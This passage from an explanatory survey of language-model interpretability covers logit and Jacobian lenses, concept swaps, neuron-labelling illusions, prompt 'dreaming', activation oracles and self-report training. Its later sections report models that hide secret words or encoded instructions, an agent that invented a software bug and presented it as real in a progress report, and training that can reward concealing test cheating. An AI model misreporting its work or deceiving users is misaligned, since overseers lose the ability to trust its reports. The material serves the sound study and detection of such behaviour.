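Training keeps the model frozen and adjusts $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ to bring the lens's predictions as close as possible to the model's final predictions. Because the lens is trained to copy the model's output, including its mistakes, it has less opportunity than an ordinary probe to learn things the model has not learned.

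On a passage from a scientific abstract, the logit lens gave no sensible predictions for GPT-Neo before layer 21, while the tuned lens did. Belrose and colleagues also identified the directions that most influenced the tuned lens and removed them from the model's activations. These directions tended to have an unusually large effect on the model's output too, which is better evidence that the model uses them than accurate predictions would be.

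However, a lens trained to match the model's final output can produce the answer too early. If the intermediate list contains enough information to predict the answer, training pushes the lens to predict it, even if the model has not computed it yet.

### Words that never reach the output

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, report this problem with the tuned lens on questions that take several steps. They replace the learned correction with one calculated from gradients:

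$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],\qquad \mathrm{lens}(h_\ell)=\mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

The matrix $J_\ell$ records how much each number in the final list would change if each number in the intermediate list rose slightly. It is averaged over 1,000 prompts, over positions $t$ in each prompt, and over positions $t'$ at or after $t$. A saliency map uses the gradient for one input, which mixes an activation's general effect with its effect in that context. Averaging leaves mostly the general effect. The result is a ranked list of words that the activation tends to make the model produce, now or later. If multiplying by $J_\ell$ left the intermediate list unchanged, the method would be the same as the logit lens.

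One of their examples shows an answer forming across layers. They gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 the sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, and it correctly answered 49. None of the relevant numbers appeared in the lens in roughly the first third of the layers. On a scale where the first layer is 0 and the last is 100, the first intermediate result, 21, reached the top of the list at around layer 71. The second, 42, reached it about eight layers later, and 49 only in the final layers. Patching the activations confirmed that the model used the intermediate results at about these depths.

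To test whether the model uses such words, Gurnee and colleagues exchanged one for another. They gave the model the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. They then swapped the directions for "spider" and "ant":

$$c=V^{\dagger}h,\qquad h'=h+V\big(\sigma(c)-c\big)$$

The columns of $V$ are the two directions, $c$ holds the amount of each in the activation $h$, and $\sigma$ swaps the two amounts. $V^{\dagger}$ is a generalised inverse, needed because the directions may overlap. If the directions are perpendicular and of length 1, and the activation contains 5 of "spider" and 1 of "ant", the edit subtracts 4 along the "spider" direction and adds 4 along the "ant" direction. The rest of the activation stays the same. The edit changed the answer from 8 to 6.

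On 50 questions of this kind, the swap produced the expected new answer in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% with the larger Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The direction for "spider" might include a little of "8", in which case the swap would change the answer directly, so Gurnee and colleagues also swapped the directions for the answers. Swapping the animals took effect earlier, by a median of about 17% of the network's depth, so the model had used the animal before it had the number.

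They also compared these word directions with the rest of the activation. For 90 questions, they built a direction for each unspoken concept without the lens, by averaging activations over prompts that implied the concept in different ways. They then split each direction into a part that 25 word directions could reproduce and a remainder. The first part accounted for only 10 to 15% of the variation, but swapping it changed the answer as expected in 61% of trials, compared with 28% for the remainder. When they swapped the remainder and held the word directions at their original values, the answer changed as expected in 6% of trials.

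### When the same information is readable but unused

The most useful experiments for testing whether a model uses the information that can be decoded from it gave the model several tasks on the same text. In the first set, the text was in a language it did not name, such as Spanish, and the researchers swapped the direction for that language with the direction for another language. In the second set, the model had to track the number of characters in a line, and the researchers replaced numbers in the forties with numbers in the sixties.

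| Task | Did the lens show the language or number? | Did the answer follow the swap? |
|---|---|---|
| Name the passage's language | Yes | Yes |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Yes | Yes |
| Continue the passage | Yes | No |
| Detect a sentence in a different language | Yes | Mostly not |
| Continue the text with line breaks of the right width | No | No |
| State the number of characters in the line | Yes | Yes |
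| Give the first letter of that number | Yes | Yes |

When the model continued a Spanish passage, the lens showed "Spanish", but replacing it with "French" left the model writing fluent Spanish. The model must therefore have relied on another encoding of the language. The lens can also miss information that the model uses, as the line breaks show. The model needed some measure of the line's length to break it in the right place, but the number did not appear in the lens. Anyone who took the lens as a complete record would have wrongly concluded that the model was not tracking the line's length.

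These tests covered eight passages for language and eleven for line length. A broader test gave similar results overall. Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten strongest word directions at each position across a range of layers, sparing the words that the model was about to produce. At the strongest setting, accuracy on two-step questions fell to almost zero, while sentiment classification and multiple-choice questions were hardly affected. Performance on mathematical problems fell less when the model could write out its working, presumably because it could read the intermediate results in its own text.

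Gurnee and colleagues interpret the word directions as a "global workspace", a term from a theory of human consciousness in which a small shared store makes information available to many processes. They take no position on whether the models have experiences, and the experimental results do not depend on this interpretation.

The lens can name only concepts that correspond to a single token, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. A list containing "spider" and "eight" does not show how the two are related. The researchers could not make sense of some readings, including nearly all of those from the first third of the layers. They do not know whether those layers lack such content or the lens fails to read it. The word directions also never explained more than 10% of the variation in the activations. A word's absence from the lens is therefore weak evidence that the model is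 not using the idea. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a well-practised harmful behaviour might bypass these directions.

Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic's models, whose weights outsiders cannot inspect. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, an explainer of the method, reproduces a small example on an open model. This shows that the calculation can run on other models, but it is far from a replication of the main findings.

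### A neuron that seemed to detect songs

The lenses start from an activation and return words. Researchers can also do the reverse and look for the text that activates a unit most. As with images, the easiest way is to search a large collection of text.

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, recorded BERT's final-layer activations for about 625,000 sentences from four collections. They took the activations at a special token at the start of each sentence, which people often use as a summary of the sentence. Among questions from Quora, those that most activated neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs. Among passages from a Wikipedia question-answering set, the top ones began with dates and described events such as talks about a football stadium. Among sentences from novels, the top ones described characters taking things out of pockets and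 briefcases.

A researcher with only the Quora questions could reasonably have called this a song neuron. To find out how common the problem was, Bolukbasi and colleagues had two people look for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without knowing which sets were random. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets that most activated a neuron, but in only 14% of the random sets. So the patterns were real, but they changed with the collection. Neurons had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four collections.

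Random directions showed patterns in 82% of sets, just as often as neurons did. A clear pattern in the top ten sentences is therefore no evidence that the language model has a unit dedicated to that pattern. In vision networks, by contrast, Bau and colleagues had found that rotating the axes of a layer reduced the number of units that matched a concept.

Part of the explanation is that each collection occupies its own region of BERT's activation space, where sentences that lie close together tend to have similar meanings. The sentences furthest in any direction are therefore likely to be neighbours that share a topic, which will depend on the collection. The study concentrated on one layer of one model and looked only informally at two earlier layers, but its remedy, testing the label on text from another source, takes little effort.

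### Dreaming in tokens

Synthesis doesn't need a fixed collection, but gradient ascent can't turn one token into another in small steps, the way it can gradually brighten a pixel. It can instead adjust the list of numbers that represents a token, but the result usually doesn't match any token.

Suppose each token's list had a single number $e$, 0 for "cat" and 1 for "dog", and a neuron's activation were $4e(1-e)$. Gradient ascent would find $e=0.5$, where the activation is 1. No word has that value, and rounding to either word gives an activation of 0. Trying every possible text is also impractical, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $2.4\times10^{56}$ prompts of 12 tokens.

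Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, use the gradient only to suggest replacements, then test the suggestions by running the model. Their objective is

$$L_\lambda(t)=f(t)+\frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i}\log p(t_i\mid t_{<i})$$

where $f(t)$ is the neuron's activation for the prompt $t$, $n$ is the number of tokens, and $p$ is the probability a language model gives each token after the ones before it. The second term penalises unlikely text, much as an image prior penalises noise. The best weight $\lambda$ differs between neurons, so the method searches with several at once:

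1. Start with eight random prompts of 12 tokens, and choose eight values of $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 10.
2. Compute the gradient for every possible replacement token at every position, and keep the 512 most promising at each.
3. Make 32 variants of each prompt by replacing one token with one of these candidates. Run all 256 variants through the model.
4. Keep the best variant for each $\lambda$, and repeat 300 times. Every 30 rounds, discard all but one prompt, which helps the search escape from dead ends.

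The search produces prompts that range from fairly natural text to gibberish with a higher activation. Thompson and colleagues studied one neuron in Pythia-12B, an open language model, in more detail by running the search 60 times. The table gives some of the prompts. Cross-entropy measures how unlikely the text is. It averages 3.7 for ordinary text of this length, with a standard deviation of 1.1.

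| Prompt | Cross-entropy | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| "Use this to program to a specific frequency, so for example" | 3.48 | 7.34 |
| "priced in relation to the previous price (ie example, if" | 3.81 | 6.71 |
| "Select Correspond with Source (For exampl," | 6.85 | 8.06 |
| "Longlowball in percent apart used number (so for example" | 7.68 | 10.13 |

The neuron responds to phrases that introduce an example, including misspelled ones and the Spanish "ejemplo". It also responds strongly when "i.e." and "example" appear together, which suggests that it adds up evidence from several phrases. People rarely write that combination, so a search of ordinary text would probably have missed it.

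The label fits only activations above about 5. Below that, many unrelated prompts excite the neuron. The search is also unreliable, since the highest activation reached varied from 2.4 to 10.2 between runs. A single run might have produced a prompt unrelated to examples. For another neuron, the dreams mixed numbered lists, the word "depending" and words for components, and no clear description emerged.

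Thompson and colleagues also compared dreaming with a search through 100 million tokens of text, using 50 random directions in each of seven layers. Dreaming produced higher activations than the search when it could use any prompt. When they kept only dreams in the normal range of fluency, the search produced slightly higher activations. Dreaming is therefore mainly useful for exploring unusual inputs, such as a misspelling or a combination designed to mislead the model. They did not test whether the prompts help people predict a neuron's activation, a task in which synthesised pictures had helped no more than photographs.

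### Asking another model to describe an activation

A list of words or a strange prompt still needs somebody to interpret it. Newer methods have a language model write the interpretation. Patchscopes inserts an activation into a prompt and lets the original model continue the text. LatentQA trains a model to answer questions about inserted activations.

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained such models on a wider range of questions. The oracle starts as a copy of the model it will examine, the target. Its prompt contains the number of the layer, one placeholder token for each activation, and a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?". Early in the oracle's own calculation, the method adds each activation $v$ to the list $h$ at its placeholder:

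$$h'=h+\lVert h\rVert\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

This rescales the activation $v$ to the length of $h$, then adds it to $h$. If $h$ is (3, 4), with length 5, and $v$ is (0, 2), then $v$ is rescaled to (0, 5) and the result is (3, 9).

Training used about a million examples of three tasks and adjusted only a small set of added weights. In the first task, the oracle answered questions about hidden instructions a chatbot had received, such as to talk like a pirate. In the second, it answered yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a statement was true. In the third, it received activations from up to 20 consecutive tokens and predicted the tokens just before or after them. The third task needs no labels, so any text can supply examples.

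Karvonen and colleagues then tested the oracles on models that withheld information. One test used 20 copies of a model, each trained to help a user guess a secret word without stating it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internal activity. In another test, the target model followed an encoded instruction that it would not reveal. The oracle identified the instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52%. The third test was whether the oracle could identify the gender that the target model assumed its user had.

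The strongest competing method without access to the activations had the target model complete a message beginning "The secret is". The oracles matched or beat this kind of method on two of the three tests. Karvonen and colleagues found that simple prompting already worked well on one practical problem, detecting made-up answers, so an oracle may not be worth using for it.

### Does the description come from the activation?

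An oracle can answer correctly using only information that was already in the text. If it can reconstruct the surrounding text from an activation, it can read that text and answer the question as any language model would. Researchers call this text inversion. For example, an oracle might recover words like "dull" and "overlong" from a film review's activations and correctly infer that the review is negative, whether or not the target model had inferred this.

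One way to check is to ask about something the text doesn't contain. Karvonen and colleagues trained target models on invented facts about 100 fictional people, such as a person's favourite food. They then gave each target only the words "My name is" and a person's name, and asked the oracle about that person. The oracle had never seen these facts, because its training used activations from the original model, and reconstructing the text would have given it only the name.

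For the open models, accuracy on these questions rose from about 5% without oracle training to about 14% with training on all three tasks. The improvement is good evidence that the oracle got some of its answers from the activations. But the target models answered more than 80% of open questions about these people correctly, so the oracle missed most of what the models could recall. It also had not learned to express uncertainty, and a user could not have told its correct answers from its many wrong ones.

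A second check tries to remove the influence of the text. Karvonen and colleagues took models trained to give bad advice about money, medicine or extreme sports, and ran the same harmless prompt through each one and through the original model. They gave the oracle only the difference in activations, in which much of the prompt's content should cancel out. An auditing program that used the oracle's descriptions scored an average of 2 out of 5, about the same as with an existing method. A score of 2 meant it had identified the subject of the bad advice.

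Another useful control is to ask the oracle the same question about the same text, using activations from the unmodified model. If the oracle still gives the fictional person's favourite food correctly, its answer is a guess. Controls matter more here than for the probes that memorised random tags, because the oracle is a large language model with far more capacity. Even a description that passes this test shows only that the information can be decoded, not that the target model uses it.

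*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) agrees that text inversion makes oracles hard to evaluate. It also finds faults in two of the training tasks (answering questions about hidden instructions and predicting nearby text). It proposes using better training conversations, text written by the target model, and activations from several layers at once, but expects these changes to solve the problems only partly.

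*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that does not need questions with known answers. One language model turns an activation into a description, and a second rebuilds the activation from the description alone. Reinforcement learning trains the two together to make the rebuilt activation match the original. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the descriptions became more informative during training, although nothing in the objective requires them to be true or readable.

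Reconstruction tests the description in a way that an oracle's answer is not tested, because a description unrelated to the activation will not help to rebuild it. It does not rule out text inversion, though. The first model could copy the surrounding text, and the second could infer the activation from it. The two models could also develop a shared code, in which the phrasing carries information that a human reader would miss, like the concept outputs that leaked an object's shape. Someone could check for this by rewording the description without changing its meaning and seeing whether the rebuilt activation gets worse.

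### Training a model to report on itself

Since a language model can answer questions, the simplest extra output is the model's report on its own behaviour. It is difficult to train the model to report accurately. Suppose it writes a program and cheats to pass the tests. If a single reward gives a point for passing but removes it when the model admits to cheating, training will favour concealment. The designer can avoid this by rewarding the report only for accuracy and not letting it affect the reward for the program. The grader still needs to know whether the model cheated, so this training directly covers only faults that somebody can detect.

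A report also depends on which information the model can put into words. In one experiment by Gurnee and colleagues, Claude thought of a sport and then named it. Swapping the word directions for "soccer" and "rugby" changed its answer to "rugby". They then tested other categories, splitting a fuller representation of each concept into a part made of word directions and a remainder. Swapping the first part moved the new concept into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the remainder, which held about 93% of the variation, did so in only 5%. Most of what the model represented about a concept therefore had little influence on what it reported.

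Asking a model a question can also change what it represents internally. In the line-length experiment, the number appeared in the lens when the researchers asked for it, but not when the model was only breaking lines. An accurate answer of "46" therefore does not mean that the model was using the number in that form before anyone asked.

Gurnee and colleagues then interrupted Claude Haiku 4.5 partway through various tasks, asked it to reflect, and trained it to answer with reflections based on a set of ethical principles. Only the reflections contributed to the loss. Afterwards they tested the model on different tasks without asking it to reflect.

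In one test, an agent had failed to find a software bug and had made one up, and the model had to write a progress report. On a scale where 0 is a full admission and 1 is presenting the invented bug as real, training lowered the average score from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing 176 word directions related to ethics and reflection raised the trained model's score to 0.22 and left the original model's at 0.25. In a second test, the instructions encouraged the model to deceive users, and training lowered the deception score from 0.38 to 0.05. Removing 63 directions raised it to 0.23, but also raised the original model's score to 0.48, so those directions explain only part of the improvement.

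Caruana's experiments would lead us to expect this, because the reflections and the ordinary answers share the same layers. Training the model on reflections changed its ordinary answers, although nobody had trained it to write honest progress reports. This change also limits what the reflections reveal. After training, words such as "ethical" and "honestly" appeared in the lens more often while the model read the test prompts, which is evidence of what the training added rather than of what the model represented before.
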